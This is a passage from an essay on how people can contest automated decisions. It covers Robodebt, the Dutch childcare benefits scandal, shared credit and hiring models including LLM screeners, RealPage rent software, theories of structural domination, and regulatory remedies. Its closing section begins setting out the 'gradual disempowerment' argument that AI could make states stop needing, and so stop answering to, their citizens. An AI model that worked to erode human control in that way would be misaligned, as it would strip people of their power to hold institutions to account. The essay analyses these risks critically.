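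The Ombudsman's staff still found a lead in a February 2015 minute that Human Services had given them. The minute, signed by Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, referred to a change in the law. They asked Social Services about it, and on 1 March the department sent them both opinions, with the false explanation that Human Services had adjusted its plans to meet the earlier concerns. Human Services never handed over two of its own internal advices that fell within the Ombudsman's request.

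The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice before finishing the investigation, along with a false reason to disregard it. It could have recommended that the departments put the legal question to the tribunal. Instead it gave substantial weight to a letter in which the head of Social Services said the scheme met the legal requirements.

Accounts of the Ombudsman's April 2017 report differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes it as finding that the system was consistent with the law. The Royal Commission thought that a later briefing for a new minister attributed statements to the report that it did not contain. Both departments used the report to defend the scheme, so the failed investigation left critics worse off than before. When the Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, the departments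 replied that averaging used the best available evidence.

### The case that reached a court

Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. A ruling there would have been public, and the department would have had to follow it in similar cases. Before the court could rule, the department recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero. Courts don't normally rule on debts that no longer exist, so the rule stayed in place after Masterton's victory, as it had after the tribunal victories.

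Legal Aid then brought a second case, on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. In September 2019, while her case was under way, the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. On 27 November it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

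The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful. This is a fair summary, but the judge didn't have to choose between two arguments because the government had conceded. The department had avoided a test of the scheme's legality for years and conceded shortly before one was due.

Contestation arguably worked in the end, since an individual without much money challenged the government and a policy worth hundreds of millions of dollars ended. But she needed a publicly funded lawyer and a court whose rulings applied beyond her own case, and she won 32 months after Carney had first explained what was wrong. That was too late for some people; the Royal Commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide.

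### Compensation and blame

The government refunded what it had collected and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to begin, paying A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

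The Royal Commission had referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the proposal in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found that the other four, including Morrison and the chief counsel of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

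The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because some of their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and it judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its findings concern particular acts of deception, but losing a tribunal case, cancelling the debt and continuing the policy required no deception, so a department with honest staff could do the same again.

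### Australian law since Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, government websites would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted both recommendations, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed them as "ongoing" in November 2024. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

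From December 2026, a narrower reform to privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people. This will help people learn that such programs are in use but will not give them a new right to contest a decision. In August 2025 the Ombudsman criticised another automated system, which cancelled jobseekers' payments. According to *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, the Ombudsman recommended that the cancellations not resume until the employment department had corrected the software errors.

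Some of the Royal Commission's other proposals deal more directly with what went wrong at the tribunal. It proposed that departments have systems to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions that settle important points of law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Learning from merits review*, urges every agency whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn from the results.

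These measures would have made Carney's ruling much harder to ignore. But senior officials at Human Services knew of his rulings and still neither appealed nor changed the policy. A stronger rule would give a department that lost on a point of law a fixed time either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. If it appealed, it would have to stop collecting the disputed debts until the court decided, since otherwise it could profit from delay. Mia's neighbour would then benefit from her victory without having to find his own payslips.

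## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: appeals under a rule the courts upheld

Most Australians who challenged an averaged debt at the tribunal won, but the government kept its rule. Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefit could also appeal, but they usually lost because the country's highest administrative court sided with the tax authority until October 2019.

In November 2020 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the committee concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years. It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials.

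### What one mistake cost

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a department of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and settles the final amount later. Parents pay the rest of the bill, and those with the lowest incomes get the most help.

Suppose Yasmin's childcare costs €12,000 a year. Her benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800, and she should pay the other €1,200, but she pays only €900. A proportional rule would set her benefit at 90% of the €11,700 the provider received, or €10,530, so she would have to return €270. Under Toeslagen's "all-or-nothing" approach, she would have lost the whole year's benefit and owed €10,800, forty times as much. She would already have spent that money on childcare. A richer parent whose benefit covered a third of the same bill would have owed €4,000 for the same mistake.

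A missing signature could have the same effect. The benefit had so many conditions that mistakes were easy to make, and until 2011 Toeslagen checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

Parents who couldn't repay could ask for a personal payment plan. They paid what they could afford for two years, after which the tax authority mostly stopped collecting the rest. But it refused a plan to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence. Without a plan, Yasmin would have had to pay €450 a month for 24 months, and if she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

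Between 2012 and 2019 the authority gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later judged 94% of the labels in a sample unjustified by the standards of 2020. An internal memo of February 2016 had proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The committee could not find out whether anyone acted on it. Under that proposal Yasmin would have got the label if she owed €10,800 but not if she owed €270, so the debt created by the all-or-nothing approach would have been treated as evidence against her.

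### The model, the rule and the officials

People often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm. That is true of part of it.

In 2013 the Dutch press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Ministers promised to be tougher, and Toeslagen began to check more claims before paying them. A model trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims scored new ones using several dozen indicators, and officials checked the suspicious ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory and had gone on from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Amnesty International's 2021 study *Xenophobic Machines* adds that officials received a risk score with no explanation, so they didn't know why they were checking a claim.

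A hypothetical example helps separate the effects of the model and the rule. There are 1,000 parents who are Dutch citizens and 1,000 who are not, and one in ten in each group has made Yasmin's mistake. The model sends three times as many non-citizens as citizens for checking.

| | Parents checked | Mistakes found | Total owed, all or nothing | Total owed, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch citizens** | 100 | 10 | €108,000 | €2,700 |
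| **Non-citizens** | 300 | 30 | €324,000 | €8,100 |

The biased model makes non-citizens owe three times as much as citizens under either rule, and the all-or-nothing rule makes everybody owe forty times as much as the other rule would. With nationality removed from the model, Yasmin would still have owed €10,800 if an official had found her mistake another way.

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue people who organised fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of every parent who used it before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach, meaning that 80% of the parents would be at fault and 20% innocent, though nobody had figures to support the split. In a case known as CAF 11, Toeslagen kept treating the parents this way after investigators had concluded that the agency was not committing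 fraud. Toeslagen also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongful payments.

The law made the all-or-nothing approach easier, but officials chose it without any call for it in the statute or the debates on the bill. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and also contains the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let Toeslagen depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that Toeslagen had to work mechanically and that exceptions would slow it down. Members of parliament considered adding the clause themselves but dropped the idea.

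### How the appeals failed

Yasmin would first have had to file an objection with Toeslagen itself. Its decisions did not make clear to parents what was wrong, it took far too long to decide objections, and the people who reviewed a decision were not independent of the person who had made it. Reports from the anti-fraud team suggest that staff thought parents were unlikely to be honest and able to prove it.

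A parent who went to court might not have seen her whole file. The Tweede Kamer committee found that in several cases the government had released information late, in part or not at all because of the legal or political result it wanted. Its criticism extended to the files officials compiled for court cases.

The rule was the biggest obstacle. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the state attorney, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut a parent's benefit to nothing if she had not paid her own contribution. He replied that it could reduce the benefit, but had to assess each case individually and had room to make the reduction proportionate. He called the strict approach only "arguable". Toeslagen believed it was dealing with fraudsters, so it took the strict approach and asked the courts to confirm it. The Council of State did not object, either then or when Toeslagen extended the approach to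 faulty paperwork.

These rulings also stopped people inside the government who wanted to be more lenient. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, thought that parents who had used an agency called Appelbloesem should pay only the contribution they had missed. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in another case. His officials had gone to court to learn what the law allowed, but they now advised him that it left no alternative, and he gave in.

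Two years later, officials at the tax authority proposed collecting only the missing contribution. The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rule. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, was willing to raise the issue with the minister, but he forgot and his staff didn't remind him.

In the reserve-strength model, a parent's chance of success was close to zero. The model leaves out a worse problem, that each judgment for Toeslagen made the next parent's case harder. A parent who appealed and lost could therefore leave the others worse off than if she had done nothing.

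The Council of State did condemn the way Toeslagen had stopped the CAF 11 parents' benefits. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families, which found that the authority had treated them unfairly and taken much too long over their objections. He reached the right conclusion, unlike his Australian counterpart that year. But Toeslagen presented CAF 11 as a single case that it had already dealt with. Less than a month after the report, Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. Toeslagen had stopped the parents' benefits as a group, but it would not compensate them as a group. Officials under Wiebes's successor apologised to the parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit, and said that any of them could ask for damages individually.

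Members of parliament, journalists and the Ombudsman kept asking questions, and the approach ended in 2019. On 9 October two junior ministers decided to develop a proportional rule. On 23 October the Council of State abandoned its earlier case law, and the government's new rule took effect on 25 December.

The judges could probably have abandoned their strict reading earlier. They had read the law as requiring full recovery, but parliament had not changed the law when the Council changed its mind, and the state attorney had seen room for a milder reading ten years before. In a 2021 review of its childcare cases, the Council's administrative law division accepted much of this and admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. A second parliamentary inquiry looked more widely at how the government treated suspected fraud. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind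 to People and the Law"), again found failures by lawmakers, government and courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

### Redress

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* on Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website. The recognised victims have got back what the authority wrongly collected, and each receives at least €30,000. The average is just over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*.

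That is too little for somebody who lost a house or a job, so parents can also claim for their actual losses. Early in 2026, about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received this money. Around 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, and the government asked them to switch to quicker routes. One of these, run by a foundation, settles about 300 claims a month but would have to settle 675 a month to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* gives both figures).

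Parents who have waited too long for a decision can go to court. Normally the judge sets Toeslagen a new deadline and orders it to pay the parent a daily penalty if it misses that too. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State ruled that this no longer worked. Decisions on actual losses had stalled completely, Toeslagen was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale, and the penalties did not make it decide faster. The Council went back to the statutory deadline of two weeks, which it knew to be unrealistic, and set the penalty at zero for a year.

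In July the district court of Midden-Nederland refused to follow the ruling. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the court held that the law does not let a judge leave out the penalty, and that without one parents cannot enforce a judgment against the state. The court gave Toeslagen 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, up to €15,000. It acknowledged that departing from the highest court was exceptional, but pointed out that the Council itself had called for contradiction and dialogue after the scandal. In August the district court of Gelderland also continued to impose penalties, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports.

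The Council heard the appeal and upheld its own approach on 2 December. The Council's summary of the judgments, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026), says that about 16,000 parents were still waiting and that Toeslagen could not tell the court how long a claim usually takes. The Council conceded that a zero penalty is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection, and it will review the matter after 3 June 2027.

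The Council has a point about incentives. Public funds pay for the penalties, and if the number of caseworkers stays the same, a parent who gets a quicker decision by suing delays someone else's. Still, if all 16,000 collected the maximum, the state would owe €240 million, which might persuade a finance ministry to hire more people. The district court also seems right that parents mainly want to know when they will hear. A date 66 weeks away is more useful to them than a two-week deadline that nobody expects Toeslagen to meet.

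Parents are also still disputing access to their files. On 25 November 2026 the Council ruled on the case of a woman who believed that Toeslagen had labelled her grossly negligent. Toeslagen said it had found no trace of this, and she said she couldn't check. According to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the agency doesn't have to hand over the whole file in such cases, but if it finds nothing it must show where and how it searched.

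The government has corrected the all-or-nothing rule, but it still pays benefits in advance and claims money back when a family's income turns out higher than expected. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) counts 576,000 high recoveries in 2024 across the benefits system. Toeslagen stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and has been restarting them in stages since 2025. The cabinet now wants to pay childcare providers directly, which would spare parents like Yasmin the debt. An earlier government spent three years preparing the same reform and dropped it in April 2018.

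### The two scandals compared

The table applies the seven conditions of contestability to both schemes as they worked before the end of 2019.

| | Netherlands: childcare benefit | Australia: Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Parents learned that they had lost the benefit, but not why officials had picked them | The department wrote to people, but about 60% in a pilot never responded |
| **Reasons** | Decisions did not make clear what was wrong | People got an income figure that they could dispute |
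| **Access** | Parents could object and appeal, but objections took far too long | People could appeal to a tribunal, but a court case took legal aid |
| **Burden of proof** | Parents had to show that every detail was in order, to officials who suspected them | People had to find old payslips that the department could have demanded from employers |
| **Independent forum** | Courts were independent but upheld the rule until October 2019 | The tribunal was independent and rejected averaging in about four out of five cases |
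| **Remedy** | Rarely any | The department cancelled the debts of those who won |
| **Correction of the rule** | December 2019, ten years after the state attorney's advice | November 2019, 32 months after the first key ruling |

The Dutch scheme would have looked much sounder than the other if judged by how often appeals succeeded. The Dutch government learned how bad its fraud labels were only when it checked a sample of them.

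To have editorial control, Yasmin would first have needed written notice of which payment was missing, time to make it, access to her file, a reviewer who had not made the original decision, and a pause on collecting the debt until the case was over. Even with all of these, she could have proved that she had paid €900 of the €1,200 and would still have owed €10,800. She also needed the power to challenge the rule itself, before a court willing to consider whether the debt was proportionate to her mistake. Proportionality was already a general principle of Dutch administrative law, so the judges would not have had to invent a standard.

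When a court believes that a statute leaves it no choice, it should have to tell parliament, and ministers should have to defend the result in public or propose a change within a fixed time. In 2012 Weekers thought the court had settled the question, while the court thought the law had, so parents had no one to turn to who would accept responsibility for the rule. When a court finds that an agency has wronged a whole group, as the Council did in CAF 11, the agency should have to look for other groups it has treated the same way. Toeslagen had a list of its anti-fraud team's cases in 2017, but the government's auditors did not start examining the other cases until September 2019.

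## Contesting outcomes that nobody decided

Officials chose the rule that ruined Dutch parents, and judges upheld it, so a parent could at least name the people who ought to change it. Other harms result from many separate choices, each of which may be defensible, and nobody chose the outcome. Someone who wants to challenge such an outcome has no obvious person to go to, because everyone she asks can truthfully say they didn't decide it.

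### Ten refusals

Suppose Ruth, who looks after elderly people in their homes, needs a loan for a car to reach them. She applies to ten lenders, and all ten refuse. They buy their credit scores from the same agency, whose model marks people down for having had many short contracts. Ruth has had eleven in four years, with hardly a gap between them. Her real chance of repaying is 0.95, but the model puts it at 0.85, and the lenders refuse anyone it puts below 0.90.

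Nadia, the plumber with another woman's debt on her file, could win by having the file corrected, but Ruth's file is accurate. If Ruth contests a refusal, the lender can show that it had the right data, treated her like every other applicant, and used the best model it could buy. An ombudsman will probably find that the lender behaved reasonably, and would find the same about the other nine. Ruth's real complaint is that all ten refused her, an outcome that no single lender decided.

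To see how many people could be in her position, imagine a million applicants who would all repay, and ten lenders that each wrongly refuse 10% of them. (The example leaves out people who wouldn't repay, since any competent lender would turn them down.)

| Refusals per applicant | Ten models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 348,678 people | 900,000 people |
| **One to nine** | 651,322 people | Nobody |
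| **All ten** | Almost certainly nobody | 100,000 people |

If errors are independent, an applicant's chance of ten refusals is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Each lender makes 100,000 mistakes in each column, so an auditor who inspected one lender at a time couldn't tell the columns apart.

The number of models matters more than the number of lenders. If one of the ten lenders switched to a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the agency's, the number of people with ten refusals would fall from 100,000 to 10,000. If another lender switched to a third unrelated model, it would fall to 1,000.

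When lenders share a model, its mistakes are also harder to discover. If they all reject people with many short contracts, nobody will find out that these people would repay. One lender that lent to them anyway would be enough to produce the evidence.

### Who gets rejected everywhere?

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. One reason for it, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can make worse decisions overall by all adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. If two firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the second firm adds no new information, whereas its own, cruder judgement might have caught a good candidate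 whom the ranking placed too low.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models recommended against 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those.

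Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If every position had rejected 42% at random, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and found more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. One likely reason for the excess is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for the next job. Some employers also shared the same model.

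Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the number of complete failures was about what chance would predict. The comparison isn't perfect, since the earlier study covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, while the pymetrics records contain recommendations. But it suggests that rejections aren't normally this concentrated on the same people.

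To test whether these applicants had simply wanted jobs that didn't suit them, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 of its models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely within a realistic range, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

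Employers now also use large language models from many companies to screen candidates. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after the developer's further training to make it useful. All ten raw models rejected the same 5.6% of applicants, and all ten finished models rejected the same 17.3%. For the finished models, this figure ranged from 12.2% for the group that fared best to 21.7% for the group that fared worst, mainly because these models were harder on older applicants.

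Some of this agreement is good, because the further training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills and degrees to the job, and models that judge well will tend to agree. In one family of models whose training the researchers could follow step by step, the same step increased the bias against older people and brought the biggest improvement in matching. A developer therefore can't leave that step out to avoid the bias without making the matching worse. The experiment used invented applicants and fairly small models, and it didn't measure how often real employers follow such advice.

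Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about firms sharing an algorithm, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof. They mainly argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. Sharing a ranking changes who is left out, but doesn't obviously make the choice worse. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find some benefits to a shared algorithm. In their model, more applicants get their first choice, and people who can send more applications have less of an advantage.

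The objection is strong for jobs but weaker for loans. A lender with a fixed pass mark doesn't have a set number of places to fill, and will lend to everybody above 0.90 as long as it can raise the money. A second opinion about Ruth could therefore lead to a loan that nobody would otherwise have made. If the ten lenders had money for only 900,000 loans between them, Hedden and Raghavan would be right about lending too.

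They also observe that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm is responsible for it. This helps people who want to contest a decision. Ruth can at least write to the agency, which in the European Union would owe her an explanation if the lenders relied strongly on its score. She would be worse off if ten lenders had separately bought ten language models that all happened to mark down short contracts, because each developer could say that it had no control over the other nine.

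### Rents that moved together

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products based their recommendations partly on confidential data from competing landlords, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. The department also alleged that the software had rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents above the competitive level. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in three metropolitan areas in the state.

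A tenant whose rent went up had nobody to appeal to, because no one had set the city's rents. Her landlord could say he had followed a recommendation, RealPage could say that landlords set their own rents, and the landlord across the street had no dealings with her.

The department and eight states got around this in August 2024 by suing RealPage under a law against agreements that restrain trade. They argued that the landlords who signed up for the software knew its design would align their prices with their competitors'. On this argument, the contracts were the wrongful act, and the companies that signed them were responsible. RealPage has always denied breaking the law.

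RealPage settled the Justice Department's price-fixing lawsuit in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty (Williams, 2025, *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from current leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will watch the company for three years.

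Competing landlords can all still use the same software. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, tells landlords they can move on "mostly with business as usual".

Renters brought their own class action. On 15 October 2026 a court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements of $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. The payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, or roughly $30 to $170 a month on a rent of $1,500. Renters will receive about $222 million after lawyers' fees and other costs. The White House had estimated that pricing software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone, though that figure covers more companies than the 41 that settled. The landlords deny wrongdoing, no court has ruled on the allegations, and the claims against RealPage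 continue. North Carolina's own case was also still going on in May.

The landlords would have been much harder to sue if they had shared nothing. Suppose ten landlords each bought a different program, and each program learned by trial and error that when it raised rents, the others followed. Rents might end up just as high, with no agreement for a court to examine.

### Bad luck or a master?

Pettit would say that nobody is dominating Ruth. According to the chapter *Republican Freedom* (2022), he thinks markets don't directly threaten republican freedom because they don't impose anyone's will. An impersonal obstacle can leave a person with fewer options, and so less able to use her freedom, but it doesn't dominate her. Hamilton illustrates the same idea with a man who takes a train seat that, unknown to him, a woman further along the line likes to sit in. He has spoiled her plans but hasn't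 done her an injustice.

A big advantage of this view is that it keeps the word "domination" for relationships in which somebody could be made to answer. Without some such limit, every shortage would count as domination. But the view leaves out how impersonal obstacles can put people in somebody's power. Ruth's manager might offer to lend her the money for the car, provided she never turns down a shift. If she accepted, she would have a master because ten lenders refused her, though none of them dominated her. Pettit can accommodate this, because he already wants enough social security that nobody has to take a patron's terms. The same reasoning would support a public lender for people in Ruth's position.

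His view is harder to reconcile with what he wrote about government. In his budget example, referendums produced a combination of taxes and spending that no voter could defend, and he thought this made the result impossible to contest. Ruth is in much the same position, because each lender can defend its own refusal but nobody can defend all ten together. Pettit could reply that a government claims authority over people and a market doesn't. *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023) rejects this distinction, arguing that markets are also systems of governance and must meet similar standards of justification, even though their authority is impersonal.

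Other philosophers think that the structure itself can wrong people. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat. She can't afford one near her work, so she settles for one about forty-five minutes' drive away, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. Everyone she deals with has behaved lawfully and decently, yet she may become homeless. Young calls this structural injustice and thinks it is more than misfortune, because Sandy's position results from what many people do under rules that people could change.

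Later writers have turned this into a claim about domination. Alex Gourevitch, who studies the nineteenth-century American labour movement, argues that workers without property suffer structural domination because they can leave any particular employer but must work for one or another. *Republican Freedom* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if freedom belongs to persons and not to single actions, it matters little whether anybody intended a constraint, and the test is whether the constraint makes someone less fit to be held responsible for what she does.

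These accounts describe Ruth's situation better than Pettit's does. She can do without any one lender, but she can't do her job without a loan from somebody. (This condition also keeps the idea within bounds. A person who can't afford the only good baker in town has a constraint that nobody intended, but she can easily live with it.)

Young doesn't say whom Ruth should write to. She says that everybody who takes part in a structure shares responsibility for it, and that they meet this responsibility by joining together to change it. Those responsible include the lenders, the agency, their other customers, and Ruth herself. This is sensible advice for a political movement, but it gives nobody in particular a duty to reply to Ruth. In Pettit's terms, Young is asking Ruth to become an author of the structure, but Ruth still has no editorial power to challenge its outcomes.

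### The state's part in it

A third possibility is that the state has to answer for the rules under which such outcomes arise. Pettit himself supplies most of the argument. In an essay on the market, he describes private life as a space shaped by custom and public law and backed by public force, and says citizens should share equally in controlling it. Ruth's ten refusals depended on laws that let agencies collect credit records and lenders buy scores, and on laws that set out what happens to people who can't pay their debts. Though the market may not have a will, the state does, and it could have written these laws differently.

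Blaming the state for everything it fails to prevent would be unreasonable, but answering for a rule only means giving reasons for it, and the reasons may be good. A shared score might be accurate enough to make loans cheaper for hundreds of thousands of people. Somebody still has to weigh that benefit against the harm to the 100,000 who get nothing. At the moment nobody does, because each lender considers only its own customers.

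This seems the most useful of the three views, because it gives Ruth someone to challenge without treating a market as a person. Its weakness is that states are much easier to challenge over what they have done than over what they have not done. The tenants with broken heaters couldn't use a court to get a law that the assembly had never considered, and Ruth can't use one to get a law about shared scores. Hamilton adds that technology companies work across borders and change their products quickly, so one state may struggle to hold them to account even if it wants to.

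### Finding somebody to answer

Governments have devices that can supply the missing addressee, though each works for some outcomes and not others.

An impact assessment requires an organisation to study the likely effects of a system before using it, and somebody has to sign the result. The EU's AI Act will require lenders to carry one out for credit scoring, once its delayed rules on high-risk systems apply. But if all ten of Ruth's lenders did this carefully, each would report that it wrongly refused 10% of good applicants. None would report the 100,000 people whom every lender refused, because no lender could identify them. The agency that sells the score and a regulator are both better placed to assess this.

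Combining every employer's figures can hide discrimination in particular jobs, though. Across all its employers, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a gap that American guidelines don't treat as serious. When Bommasani and colleagues examined the positions one by one, they found a gap large enough to raise a legal concern in more than a tenth of those with enough data. The positions with such a gap received a quarter of all applications from Black people. Separating the figures conceals people whom every employer rejects, so an assessor has to look at both the combined and the separate figures. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues point to research showing that the law has had little effect, because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

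Collective actions can challenge a pattern that no single claimant could prove. In the RealPage litigation, they obliged 41 companies to pay for what each tenant had experienced as an ordinary rent increase. But claimants must still show that somebody committed a legal wrong. If the lenders made no agreement and broke no rule, 100,000 people in Ruth's position have no better case than she has alone.

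A class also consists of people the lawyers can identify. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), define their class in a published notice as people who paid rent at a property with a licence for the software. Someone who looked at those flats, couldn't afford them and moved to another town is not a member, although she may have lost more than anybody who stayed.

Market investigations come closest to what Ruth needs. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market that isn't working well even if no company has broken the law, and it can order companies to change how they operate. A financial regulator with similar powers could ask all ten lenders for their refusals, match them by applicant, and count the people whom every lender turned down. As the researchers did with pymetrics, it could also run the same applicants through every lender's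 model to see whether any of them would have approved them. The researchers could do that only because one company agreed to give them its data, but a regulator could require the lenders to hand theirs over.

It could also order an experiment. On a loan like Nadia's, a lender earns 600 if the borrower repays and loses 5,400 if she defaults. If the model is right about people who score 0.85, each loan to one of them will lose the lender 300 on average. If they are really like Ruth, each loan will earn it 300. So 1,000 trial loans would either earn about 300,000 or cost that much to settle the question. No lender has much reason to try it alone, since its rivals could copy the discovery without sharing the cost. A regulator could make all ten share it, at a price of about 30,000 each if the model turns out to be right. (Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm tends to explore too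 little in this way, though they think a better-designed one might not.)

The main weakness of market investigations is that the regulator decides whether to open one, and it can refuse Ruth's request. British law partly remedies this with the "super-complaint", which lets certain approved consumer groups complain that some feature of a market is seriously harming consumers. The authority then has 90 days to publish a response with its reasons, and the financial regulator has a similar duty. Either may decide to do nothing, but opponents can dispute the published reasons.

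A consumer group also has to know about the harm before it can complain. Ruth has ten refusal letters, all of them accurate. Neither she nor the group can tell whether 100,000 other people have received the same ten unless lenders have to report their refusals in a form that lets someone match them up.

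## Whether institutions run largely by AI can stay open to challenge

A regulator could compare the refusals from Ruth's ten lenders, but only if a government gave it the power and the money. One reason governments have done this in the past is that they needed the people they governed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this reason while leaving elections, courts and complaints offices in place.

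### Why states have listened

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, though not that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or going on strike, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and most of them have to cooperate willingly because no government can force everybody at once. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive.

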